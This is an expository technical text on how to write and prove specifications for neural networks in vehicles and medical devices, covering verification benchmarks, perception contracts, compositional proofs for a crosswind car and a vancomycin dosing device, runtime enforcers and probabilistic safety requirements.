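| Robustness of small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Robustness and monotonicity of an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Agreement between a generated image and the distance it should show | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Robustness of an image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |

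The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the 2017 tool had taken about 50 hours on property 6 alone.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor indicator of how strong a property is. In the VGGNet-16 benchmark, some problems allow changes to a single pixel and others to all of them. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a camera on a moving car would vibrate. The networks in the transformer benchmark had to be shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of the test images correctly.

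Provable robustness also reduces accuracy. One benchmark uses networks that developers trained specifically for provable robustness, on small photographs in ten classes. One of these networks classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a tool can prove the answer robust to changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

All benchmarks in the main part now also exist in VNN-LIB 2.0, and four others exist only in that version. Judging by its name, one of the four concerns the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks, a property that compares two runs.

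The competition also had to decide what counts as a violation when a value is very close to a limit. A verification tool and the program that runs the network may round differently, so an output can lie just inside a limit for one and just outside it for the other. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated bounds by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. A specification for a vehicle needs a similar rule, because the network runs on different hardware in the car than in the laboratory.

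### No formula for a pedestrian

The braking car has to detect pedestrians, but none of the forms above can express this requirement for a camera image. The precondition would have to be "x shows a pedestrian", and pedestrians, like cars, have no definition in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task in which a network imitates human perception. A conventional program that detects pedestrians has the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the task.

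Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a person to label each photograph. The resulting specification covers only images close to those photographs. It does not cover a pedestrian in a pose that nobody photographed, and it may not cover a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training.

Leaving out the precondition does not work either. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive to. A verifier that may use any pixel values always finds a counterexample, but it is typically an image without texture that no camera on a road would produce.

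Their answer is to learn the precondition. For the requirement "if the road bends sharply to the right, never suggest steering sharply to the left", people label training images according to whether the road bends to the right. A second network h then learns to recognise these images from the values in the first network's last layers. The specification becomes

∀x. h(x) = 1 ⇒ f(x) is not "far left"

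A tool only has to analyse the last layers, which makes the problem small enough to solve. To exclude unrealistic images, Cheng and colleagues also restrict the values in these layers to the range seen in the training images. A monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves that range, because the proof doesn't cover values outside it.

With this method they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests driving straight on. For some conditions, such as vehicles in the neighbouring lane, h was barely more accurate than chance, probably because the last layers keep only information that the network needs for its own output. The proof also depends on the accuracy of h. If h overlooks a bend in 1% of images, the proof does not cover those images, although the requirement applies to them.

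### Specifying over the scene

A different approach is to describe the scene instead of the image. Let s list what is in front of the camera: the objects, their types and positions, the road and the weather. A rendering function R turns s into the image R(s). "Pedestrian" is then simply a value in s, and a precondition can use it:

∀s. (s contains a pedestrian within 40 metres) ⇒ f(R(s)) reports a pedestrian

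Seshia and colleagues use the same idea to define a better kind of robustness, in which similar scenes must lead to similar outputs:

∀s, s′. s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Moving a pedestrian half a metre to the left changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, so pixel robustness does not cover this change. In the scene description, the same move changes only one number slightly.

The weak point is R, because the formula covers only the images that R renders. What it implies for real images depends on how closely R's images match the camera's. When R is a simulator, engineers test the property on scenes sampled from a program written in a language such as Scenic.

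When R is itself a neural network, a verifier can analyse R and f together. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a camera that looks at the vehicle ahead. The first network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. The second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires that for all distances in a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range with the same centre. This is close to what the braking car needs, and the combined network has only five inputs. But the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it doesn't cover snow if that network never learned to generate snow.

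### Specifying behaviour over time

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, treat the network as a source of reports about objects and leave its pixels and neurons out of the specification. Their logic has variables for objects and operators that look back in time. In slightly simplified notation, their basic requirement on a detector is

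φ₁ = ∀y. ( pedestrian(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ X → ∃z. ( reported_pedestrian(z) ∧ gap(y, z) ≤ ε ) )

Here y stands for an object that is really there and z for one that the network reports. For every real pedestrian within X metres, the network must report a pedestrian at almost the same place. The meaning of "pedestrian" comes from a simulator or from people who have labelled a recording, not from the formula, so engineers can use the formula in tests but not in a car on the road. The formula also permits false alarms, so a network that reports pedestrians everywhere satisfies it.

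A single missed image rarely matters, so Bensalem and colleagues also allow the network to miss an object once in X images, with X now a number of images. With ⊖ᵗ for "t images ago", the formula for X = 10 is

G ( ¬φ₁ → ⊖¹φ₁ ∧ ⊖²φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ⊖⁹φ₁ )

If the detection fails now, it must have been correct in each of the previous nine images. For a car travelling at 20 m/s and taking 20 images per second, one missed detection corresponds to one metre of road. The formula is stricter than its English version at the start of a recording. The third image, for example, has no image five places before it, and a statement about an image that does not exist is false in this logic, so a single early miss violates the formula.

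Another of their formulas differs more from the accompanying sentence. The sentence prohibits a car from moving if it has sensed a red light within the last second, so a moving car breaks the rule as soon as it senses the light. The formula prohibits the car from moving only if it sensed a red light more than a second ago and hasn't stopped since. This gives the car a second to stop, which is probably what the researchers meant.

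Other logics don't require knowing what is actually in the scene, because they compare the network's outputs with each other. Timed quality temporal logic can place requirements on the same object across successive images. For example, an object classified as a pedestrian with at least 80% confidence must still be classified as a pedestrian, with at least 60% confidence, in the next five images. Spatio-temporal perception logic adds regions of the image, so a formula can also require that the boxes around an object in successive images overlap. Bensalem and colleagues regard timed quality temporal logic as narrower than their own logic, which can also express requirements on the whole system.

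A car can check such consistency rules while it drives, because the check needs only the network's own reports. A violation is a clear sign of an error, since no real object changes from a pedestrian to a lamppost and back within a quarter of a second. The absence of violations is much weaker evidence that the network is correct, because a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule about confidence, and so does one that consistently classifies a pedestrian as a lamppost.

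### Specifying only the error

The control software of the braking car does not use the word "pedestrian" at all. It uses a distance, so the network's specification can be limited to the error in that distance:

G ( −5 ≤ d_s − d_p ≤ 2 )

The sensed distance may be up to 2 metres too long or 5 metres too short. The limits differ because a reading that is too long delays braking, while one that is too short only makes the car brake early. The requirement on the whole car determines how large these limits may be. For the car in a crosswind, the corresponding specification limits the error in its distance from the centre of the lane.

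This also covers missed objects. If the network misses a lorry 40 metres away and reports 200 metres, the error is 160 metres. Misclassifying the lorry as a bus does not matter as long as the distance is right.

The formula relates the network's output to the true distance, so engineers can't prove it by analysing the network alone. They can measure the error with a more accurate instrument on test drives, or calculate it in a simulator, where the true distance is known. They still have to decide what counts as an obstacle, such as whether to include a plastic bag on the road.

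For a car with conventional control software, this is usually the most useful specification, because a proof about the braking model can use the limits directly. An end-to-end network doesn't output a distance, so its specification has to use the scene or a learned precondition, as in the Audi example.

### What the interface has to state

A limit on the error is meaningful only if both sides agree on what the number means. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Xi Zheng and colleagues, lists what the interface between a network and conventional software should define. Applied to the braking car, the list might read:

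| Item | Statement for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Object vocabulary | An obstacle is any solid object in the lane more than 15 centimetres high |
| Coordinates | The distance runs along the lane, from the front bumper to the nearest point of the obstacle |
| Units | Metres |
| Period of validity | 0.2 seconds from the moment the camera took the image |
| Uncertainty | At most 2 metres too long or 5 metres too short, up to 80 metres, in daylight |
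| Provenance | Number of the image and version of the network |
| Unknown | A separate value for "cannot tell" |

The period of validity has to start when the camera takes the image, because the network needs time to process it. If the vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance reading that was exact 0.3 seconds ago is now 6 metres too long, three times the permitted error. The uncertainty can also depend on the situation, for example 1 metre at short range and 4 metres at long range.

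Zheng and colleagues recommend writing these statements as contracts. The assumptions would cover sensor quality, weather and the permitted delay, and the expected properties would cover the range, accuracy and timing of the output. They add that such a contract only documents what the network should do, and somebody still has to supply evidence that it does. The contract also needs a version number and has to change with the network, since a retrained network may be more accurate in rain and less accurate at night.

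The separate value for "unknown" matters most for safety. In the earlier example of the parked lorry, the network reported 200 metres because it had detected nothing. The same number would have meant an empty road, so the software had no reason to slow down. Zheng and colleagues want a network to report "unknown", or a degraded status, whenever its assumptions fail, the data are missing or contradictory, or the uncertainty exceeds its limit. The accuracy requirement then becomes

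G ( unknown ∨ −5 ≤ d_s − d_p ≤ 2 )

A network that always answers "unknown" satisfies this formula, just as a parked car satisfies a minimum distance. So the specification needs a second requirement for the conditions in which the network is meant to work:

G ( in_domain → F_[0,0.2] ¬unknown )

Within the operational design domain, the network may output "unknown" for at most 0.2 seconds at a time. A car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time, so its software has to subtract up to 4 metres from the last valid distance to a stationary obstacle. If "unknown" lasts longer, either the car has left its domain or the network has violated its specification. The software needs a rule for this case too, such as braking gently until it receives a valid distance.

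## Deriving the component's specification from the system's requirement

The limits on the distance network's error, at most 2 metres too long or 5 metres too short, were example values. In a real project, an engineer has to calculate such limits from the requirement on the whole vehicle and show that the vehicle is safe with any network that stays within them.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide this task into two proofs. They write the complete system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is again the requirement on the whole system, and ψ now stands for the specification of the network. The two claims to prove are

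ψ(N)

∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The claim ψ(N) concerns only the network, and a neural network verifier can check it. The other claim is that the system meets its requirement with any function f that satisfies ψ. An engineer can prove this in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Together, the two claims imply Φ(W(S(N))). If the manufacturer retrains the network, the engineer only has to repeat the proof of ψ(N).

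Finding ψ is the difficult part. If it is too weak, some function satisfies it and still crashes the car, so the claim about f is false. If it is too strong, training may never produce a network that meets it. ψ must also be a formula the verifier can handle.

### The crosswind car

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car in a crosswind, a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990 with a conventional controller. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide and must never leave it, so its distance y from the centre must stay within 3 metres on either side. In each time step, the network receives the new and the previous sensor reading of y, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity v. The wind speed w can change by at most 1 per step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. With g for the change in the wind and e for the sensor error, one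 step looks like this:

```
wind       w₁ = w₀ + g₁
position   y₁ = y₀ + v₀ + w₁
reading    s₁ = y₁ + e₁
velocity   v₁ = v₀ + N(s₁, s₀)
```

The specification ψ requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

| N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀ | < 1.25

To see why this is enough, calculate the next position, y₂ = y₁ + v₁ + w₂. Inserting the equations for v₁ and w₂ gives

y₂ = y₁ + (v₀ + w₁) + N(s₁, s₀) + g₂

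The position equation says that v₀ + w₁ is the distance the car has just moved, y₁ − y₀. Replacing it, and then writing each position as the reading minus its error, gives

y₂ = [ N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀ ] − 2e₁ + e₀ + g₂

The expression in square brackets is the one that ψ limits. The other terms have known limits too:

| Source | Largest effect on the next position (m) |
|---|---|
| Error in the new reading, which counts twice | 0.5 |
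| Error in the previous reading | 0.25 |
| Network | less than 1.25 |
| Change in the wind | 1 |
| Total | less than 3 |

If the last two positions were on the road, the next one is too. The argument requires both sensor readings to be within 3.25 metres, which holds because the positions were within 3 metres and the sensor's error is at most 0.25 metres. By induction, a car whose first two positions are on the road stays on it. This includes any car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, because it moves at most 1 metre in its first step.

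The expression 2s₁ − s₀ equals s₁ + (s₁ − s₀), which is where the car would be next if it moved as far again as it did in the last step. The network's output has to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25 metres. Suppose the previous reading was 1.0 and the new one is 1.5. The prediction is 2.0, so the output must lie between −3.25 and −0.75. With the worst possible errors in the readings, the car was really at 0.75 and is now at 1.75, so it would drift to 2.75. An output of −0.8 brings this back to 1.95, and the worst wind pushes it out to 2.95. With an output of −0.7, which ψ forbids, the car would end up at 3.05, off the road.

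The 1.25 metres are therefore the network's share of a 3-metre error budget. A sensor with an error of up to 0.5 metres would use 1.5 metres of the budget and leave only 0.5 metres for the network. The share also depends on the requirement for the whole car, Φ, which treats the car as a point. For a car 1.8 metres wide to keep all its wheels on the road, its centre must stay within 2.1 metres, which reduces the network's share from 1.25 to 0.35 metres.

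The wind speed does not appear in ψ. It may grow by 1 in every step without limit, but its effect appears in the difference between the two readings the network receives. A network can satisfy ψ and still make the car weave, steering alternately to 1.2 metres on the left and 1.2 metres on the right, even in still air. The earlier requirement that the car return to within 0.2 metres of the centre and stay there would need a stronger ψ and a more accurate sensor.

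### Connecting the two proofs

Like many networks, the crosswind network takes rescaled inputs, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the missing link between such scaled numbers and physical quantities the embedding gap. Engineers have usually written the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and relied on their own judgement that the three versions mean the same thing.

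With the Vehicle language, the engineer writes ψ once, in metres, together with the conversion. The compiler then produces a training penalty, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the theorem prover. Vehicle originally supported one theorem prover, Agda. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved in each of the four that the crosswind car never leaves the road.

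None of the four provers examines the network itself. Each treats N as an unknown function and takes ψ(N) as given, because Marabou has checked it. An error in Marabou or in the Vehicle compiler could therefore make the whole proof worthless, and Daggitt and colleagues hope that verifiers will in future supply certificates for the provers to check. There is also the risk that somebody retrains the network and keeps the old proof. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle compares a fingerprint of the network file with the one it stored at verification, and a changed file invalidates the proof. The versions for Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet have this check. (The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a real processor rounds.)

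### A dosing device

Daggitt and colleagues also applied the method to a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. Φ requires that the concentration never exceed a limit C_safe.

After a single dose D, the concentration rises while the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body eliminates it:

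C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V · (k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

Here k_a and k_e are the rates of absorption and elimination, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration peaks at time ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e). The specification ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak concentration from the new dose to be at most C_safe.

The proof is again by induction. Between doses, the concentration left from earlier doses only falls, and the new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays below the limit. The published proof files use rates of 4.5 and 3.5, a volume of 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, a dose D adds at most about 0.0415 D to the concentration, so a patient whose concentration is 20 may receive a dose of up to about 240.

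The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover to establish permanent safety for a neural network controlling a continuous process. It rests on several assumptions:

- The body behaves like a single container of blood.
- The device waits until each dose has passed its peak before giving the next.
- The device knows the concentration exactly. If a blood test could read 2 units too low, ψ would have to leave 2 units of room.
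- The patient is between 18 and 89 years old and weighs between 50 and 100 kilograms, with similar limits on temperature and white blood cells.

The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal rates, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time, so the network must be checked again for a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly. Because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, the researchers also had to change the property slightly. For concentrations within 1% of the limit, the network only has to keep the dose below 0.001. At the limit, such a dose could still raise the concentration by about 0.00004.

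Daggitt and colleagues trained a small network directly from the specification to show that a network can satisfy it. ψ only protects against overdoses, so a network that gave hardly any of the drug would also pass.

### The braking car

In the earlier proof, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds, the car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate only if its physical distance d_p to the obstacle is more than 36.0 metres. But the software receives only the sensed distance d_s.

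Only an overestimate is dangerous. Suppose ψ guarantees that d_s is never more than 2 metres above d_p. Then d_s > 38.0 implies d_p > 36.0, so the software has to compare the sensed distance with 38.0 metres instead of 36.0. With that change, the proof holds for every network that satisfies ψ. Other errors have their own price:

| What may be wrong | Required sensed distance at a sensed speed of 20 m/s (m) |
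|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 |
| Distance up to 2 m too long | 38.0 |
| Distance up to 5% too long | 37.8 |
| Speed up to 1 m/s too low | 39.6 |
| Distance up to 2 m too long and speed up to 1 m/s too low | 41.6 |

The requirement to make progress limits how large the distance error may be. Safety alone sets no limit, because the software can compensate for any fixed error by braking earlier. Suppose the car, when travelling at 20 m/s, must be free to accelerate whenever the next 60 metres are clear. If the network may read up to u metres too short and o metres too long, it might report only 60 − u metres, and the software needs a reading of more than 36.0 + o metres to accelerate. So u + o must be less than 24 metres. The example limits of 5 and 2 metres satisfy this easily.

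The proof also needs the limit to hold every time the software runs. Suppose instead that the network may miss the obstacle in one image out of ten, as Bensalem and colleagues allow, and that the software runs once per image. At 20 m/s, each miss can make the car accelerate for 0.1 seconds when it should be braking, which leaves it up to 2.7 metres less room to stop. Later braking does not recover this room, because the gap then shrinks as fast as the stopping distance. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds, long enough for three or four misses.

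The engineer could add 10 metres to the required distance, but changing the software requires a smaller increase. The software could accelerate only when two successive readings allow it. At least one of those readings is correct, and that one is at most 0.1 seconds old. The required sensed distance then rises only once, from 38.0 to 40.7 metres. The network's specification can be weaker because the software checks two readings.

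### Networks that control continuous motion

If the network replaces the control software, an engineer can take ψ directly from the hybrid program, as Prebet, Teuber and Platzer do in their study of the highway car. Teuber and colleagues use their verifier, NCubeV, to check that a network stays inside the control envelope that they proved safe for unlimited time in KeYmaera X. Daggitt and colleagues object that Teuber and colleagues combined the two results with pen and paper, so no program checked that the condition in KeYmaera X was the same as the one in NCubeV.

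The braking car's condition for accelerating contains v². NCubeV can handle this, but Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and Vehicle reports an error for any others. An engineer with a linear verifier can divide the speeds into ranges and use the highest speed in each. Between 19 and 20 m/s, the network would then have to brake at any distance up to 36.0 metres, although at 19 m/s it only needs to brake at distances up to 32.6 metres. Narrower ranges reduce this unnecessary braking but require more checks.

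### Perception contracts

The second half of the method still works for a network that reads camera images, because the proof for the braking car holds for any network within the error limit. Proving ψ(N) is the problem, because nobody can show that the network stays within that limit by analysing the network alone.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two halves as conditions on a perception contract, a notion from earlier work by Mitra's group. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that the perception system may give. Let R be a set of safe states in which the controller can keep the car if perception is perfect. For the braking car, R contains the states where the car still has room to stop, and M(x) contains all readings from 5 metres below the true distance to 2 metres above it. The contract must meet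 two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state in R, and under all the stated lighting and weather conditions, the real output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, the controller keeps the car in R if it receives any output in M(x).

Engineers can prove that a perception contract is correct, but they can only test whether the learned component conforms to it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm refines a contract using both the data and the safety requirement, and finds conditions under which the system may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

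A car on the road does not know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse to find the states that could have produced the current output. For the braking car, a reading of 40 metres means a true distance between 38 and 45 metres. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these, 38 metres, in effect subtracting 2 metres from the reading. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly maps each perceived value to its possible error.

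Miao and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. With two standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, but in no others. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the driving time by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

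In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was at some point outside the set of states that the correction considered. The researchers had trained another neural network to estimate this set from about 5,000 examples, rather than deriving it from a proven contract. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so a proof that assumes conformance did not apply to the remaining 8.8%.

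The results also differed by controller. With the same networks and the same correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios and another in only 6. An error limit that is adequate for one controller may be too loose for another, so a manufacturer who changes the control software has to check the network's specification again.

### Computing the weakest assumption

In the examples so far, a person had to find ψ, but a program can calculate it for systems with a finite number of states. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the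 line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers divided the distance into three ranges (left, centre, right) and the angle into three (turned left, straight, turned right). They modelled the controller and the aircraft with these nine combinations but left out the network, so the model allowed any estimate, however wrong. A program then worked backwards from the forbidden states and removed every estimate that would lead to one. The remaining estimates form the weakest assumption. A network keeps the aircraft safe in this model if and only if it satisfies this assumption, so any other correct specification is at least as strict.

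From this result, the program also derives rules for single images. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees further to the right. The network may then give three answers:

| Estimated position | Estimated angle |
|---|---|
| Right | Turned right |
| Right | Straight |
| Centre | Turned right |

Two of these estimates are wrong, but in each case the controller correctly turns left. A test that counted every wrong estimate as a failure would be stricter than safety requires. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such rules to work out requirements for the network.

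The method still works when the distance is divided more finely. With three ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving TaxiNet satisfies the assumption is not feasible, because nobody can model the camera and all possible lighting precisely. They suggest using a monitor to check the assumption during operation instead. Because the aircraft does not know its true position, they calculated a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. They also used probabilities to estimate how often the real network would violate it. This version works because the modelled aircraft always moves exactly as commanded, so the monitor can work out its position from a known starting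 point and the commands. A real aircraft also moves with the wind and skids on wet ground, which would make the monitor's calculation wrong.

### Analysing network and vehicle together

Other tools, such as CORA and JuliaReach, use joint reachability analysis, which avoids writing ψ. They start with the set of all possible initial states and calculate which states the system can reach after one step, after two steps, and so on, passing each set through both the network and the equations of motion. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated. The annual competition ARCH-COMP has a category for systems with neural network controllers.

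The exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so the tools use simpler and slightly larger ones, and the excess can grow with each step. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the tools in ARCH-COMP typically prove safety only for a limited time, rarely more than a few hundred steps. At 0.1 seconds per step, 300 steps are half a minute of driving. Adding more steps may not help. In the crosswind car example, the wind speed can be anything up to 100 after 100 steps and up to 200 after 200 steps, so the set of reachable states never stops growing. The proof by induction avoids this because it needs only the last two positions.

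For a short manoeuvre, analysing a limited number of steps is enough. The braking car stops from 20 m/s in 34 steps, and the engineer does not have to find ψ. But the result applies only to one network with one controller. If the network is retrained, the tool has to repeat the whole analysis, including the physics. The tool also needs either a network whose inputs are physical quantities or a model of the camera.

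### Searching for the errors that matter

When a proof isn't feasible, testers can still use the system's requirement to choose which situations to test. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia developed compositional falsification for this purpose, and *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, describes the procedure for an emergency braking system that must stay 2 metres from any obstacle. It begins with two simplified analyses of the whole car, one assuming that the network classifies every image correctly and the other that it classifies every image incorrectly. The situations that are safe under the first assumption but unsafe under the second form the region of uncertainty, the only region where the network's errors determine whether the car is safe.

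Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s², its camera can detect obstacles up to 40 metres away, and it has a reliable radar with a range of 15 metres. Ignoring reaction times, the car can stop within 15 metres from any speed up to 13.4 m/s, so at these speeds it is safe even if the network detects nothing. Above 21.9 m/s it cannot stop within 40 metres, so it hits the obstacle even with a perfect network. The region of uncertainty lies between these speeds.

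A second program searches for classification errors in images from this region. It varies features of the scene, such as the brightness and the position of the car ahead, and spreads its samples evenly over the possible combinations. The analysis of the whole car then checks whether each error leads to a violation. If one does, the testers have found a real failure. If not, the program narrows the region and continues.

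The region can also serve as a precondition in the network's specification. In the example, ψ needs to require correct detection only between 13.4 and 21.9 m/s. A manufacturer could then focus its training images on scenes that drivers meet at those speeds, but the car must not exceed 21.9 m/s.

### Enforcing safety while the system runs

Another approach tries to avoid the need for a network specification. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally drives the car, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if a monitor detects that the car is about to become unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends this design for systems that contain large general-purpose models, which are too complex to verify.

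A related design checks each command separately. In the crosswind example, a few lines of code could replace any network output that violates ψ with s₀ − 2s₁, which cancels the predicted position exactly. The car then stays on the road with any network, even an untrained one. In the braking example, similar code would replace "accelerate" with "brake" whenever the sensed distance is too short. The engineers still have to derive ψ, but the code enforces it, so they don't have to prove that the network satisfies it.

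A network that the enforcer constantly overrides is of little use, so the manufacturer still needs a requirement on the network's ordinary performance. The enforcer must also act in time and keep working when other software fails. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (De Niz, 2022) describes enforcers that run in a protected part of the computer, separate from the untrusted software.

De Niz also gives an example in which the enforcer's rule depends on the available sensor. A vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s² has a laser sensor with a range of 20 metres and a sonar with a range of 5 metres. It may travel at up to 20 m/s with the laser and up to 10 m/s with the sonar alone, because these are the highest speeds from which it can stop within each range. If the laser fails at 20 m/s, the enforcer brakes to 10 m/s and then relies on the sonar. The vehicle travels 15 metres while slowing down, so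 an obstacle that was just beyond the laser's range is then 5 metres away, where the sonar can detect it. These figures allow no reaction time. A delay of 0.1 seconds would add 2 metres to the stopping distance, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle.

The main objection to enforcement is that the enforcer needs to know the state of the world, and it may get this information from the network it is supposed to guard against. In the earlier example of the parked lorry, an enforcer that used the network's reading of 200 metres would not brake either. Păsăreanu and colleagues raise the same problem with their monitor, because the aircraft has no way of knowing its position except through the network. Enforcement can therefore replace the specification of a network that chooses commands, but not that of a network that perceives. Even the crosswind enforcer works only if its readings are within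 0.25 metres of the truth. If a camera network supplies those readings, this accuracy requirement is a specification for that network.

One response is to monitor perception as well. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions (2024)*, a survey of such monitors, advises against blindly trusting a network's perception in decisions that affect safety. But a monitor can miss errors too, so someone has to specify which ones it must catch.

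The other response is to give the enforcer a separate sensor that does not depend on learning. The proof then does not depend on the network, but the car has to drive more slowly. In the example with the 15-metre radar, an enforcer that relies only on the radar has to limit the car to 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h. To allow higher speeds, the enforcer has to rely on the camera, and the proof again needs a limit on the camera network's error.

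## Stating requirements with probabilities

The proof for the braking car needs a limit on the network's error that always holds, and engineers usually cannot establish one for a network that reads camera images. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that a model learned from examples is never provably correct, because it generalises from observations.

If the limit were so large that no reading could exceed it, the car could hardly move. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) say in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that some earlier work chose a plausible limit by hand, but that this cannot give a formal guarantee. The usual alternative is a limit that holds with a stated probability when conditions follow a stated distribution.

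### Writing the requirement

Here are five ways to put a probability into the braking car's specification, with example values:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure probability per hour | P(collision in one hour of driving) ≤ 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure probability per mission | P(collision in one half-hour journey) ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure probability per demand | P(collision, given that an obstacle appears) ≤ 10⁻⁵ |
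| Chance constraint | At every reading, P(d_s − d_p ≤ 2) ≥ 0.999 |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | P≥0.99999 [ G (v > 0 → d > 5) ] |

If an obstacle appears once in 100 hours on average, a collision probability of 10⁻⁵ per obstacle is equivalent to a rate of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about 40 collisions a year. The safety standard IEC 61508 uses failure per demand, which suits emergency braking because the system rarely has to brake.

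A chance constraint is an ordinary condition that may fail with a small probability. The one in the table applies to each reading separately, and the car takes 34 readings while it stops from 20 m/s. All 34 are within the limit with a probability of at least 96.6%, since each can add at most 0.1% to the risk. To have 99.9% for the whole stop, the engineer has to put the probability outside the "always":

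P( G (d_s − d_p ≤ 2) ) ≥ 0.999

The last row of the table is in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds a probability operator, P, to temporal logic. The formula requires that at least 99.999% of runs keep the minimum distance, so the engineer must also say what counts as one run, such as one approach to an obstacle. The engineer can also write P=? [ F collision ] to have a program calculate the probability of a collision. The program needs a model that assigns probabilities to events. If the modeller can't assign a probability to an event, such as another driver's decision to brake, the program assumes the least favourable choice.

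These requirements apply to all runs together, like the mean reaction time in the earlier example. A single run, with or without a collision, cannot show whether the system meets them.

The earlier proof can still be used. Since it excludes a collision while the readings stay within the limits, the probability of a collision in one approach is at most the probability that some reading exceeds them. If the limits hold throughout 99.999% of approaches, the car meets its requirement per obstacle. (This assumes that the brakes and the computer never fail. Otherwise they need a share of the 10⁻⁵ too.)

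### Five misses in a row

Engineers often have only an error rate per image, or frame. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the car is in danger if it misses five frames in a row. The probability that it misses five given frames depends on how the misses are related:

| Relation between misses | Probability of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁵ |
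| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All five frames are always missed together | 10⁻³ |

The last figure is the highest possible, because missing all five frames cannot be more likely than missing the first. At 20 frames per second, with an obstacle always in view, a detector with independent misses would miss it in five frames in a row about once in 1.6 million years. The detector in the second row would do this about five times an hour. Both detectors would have the same error rate on a set of unrelated photographs.

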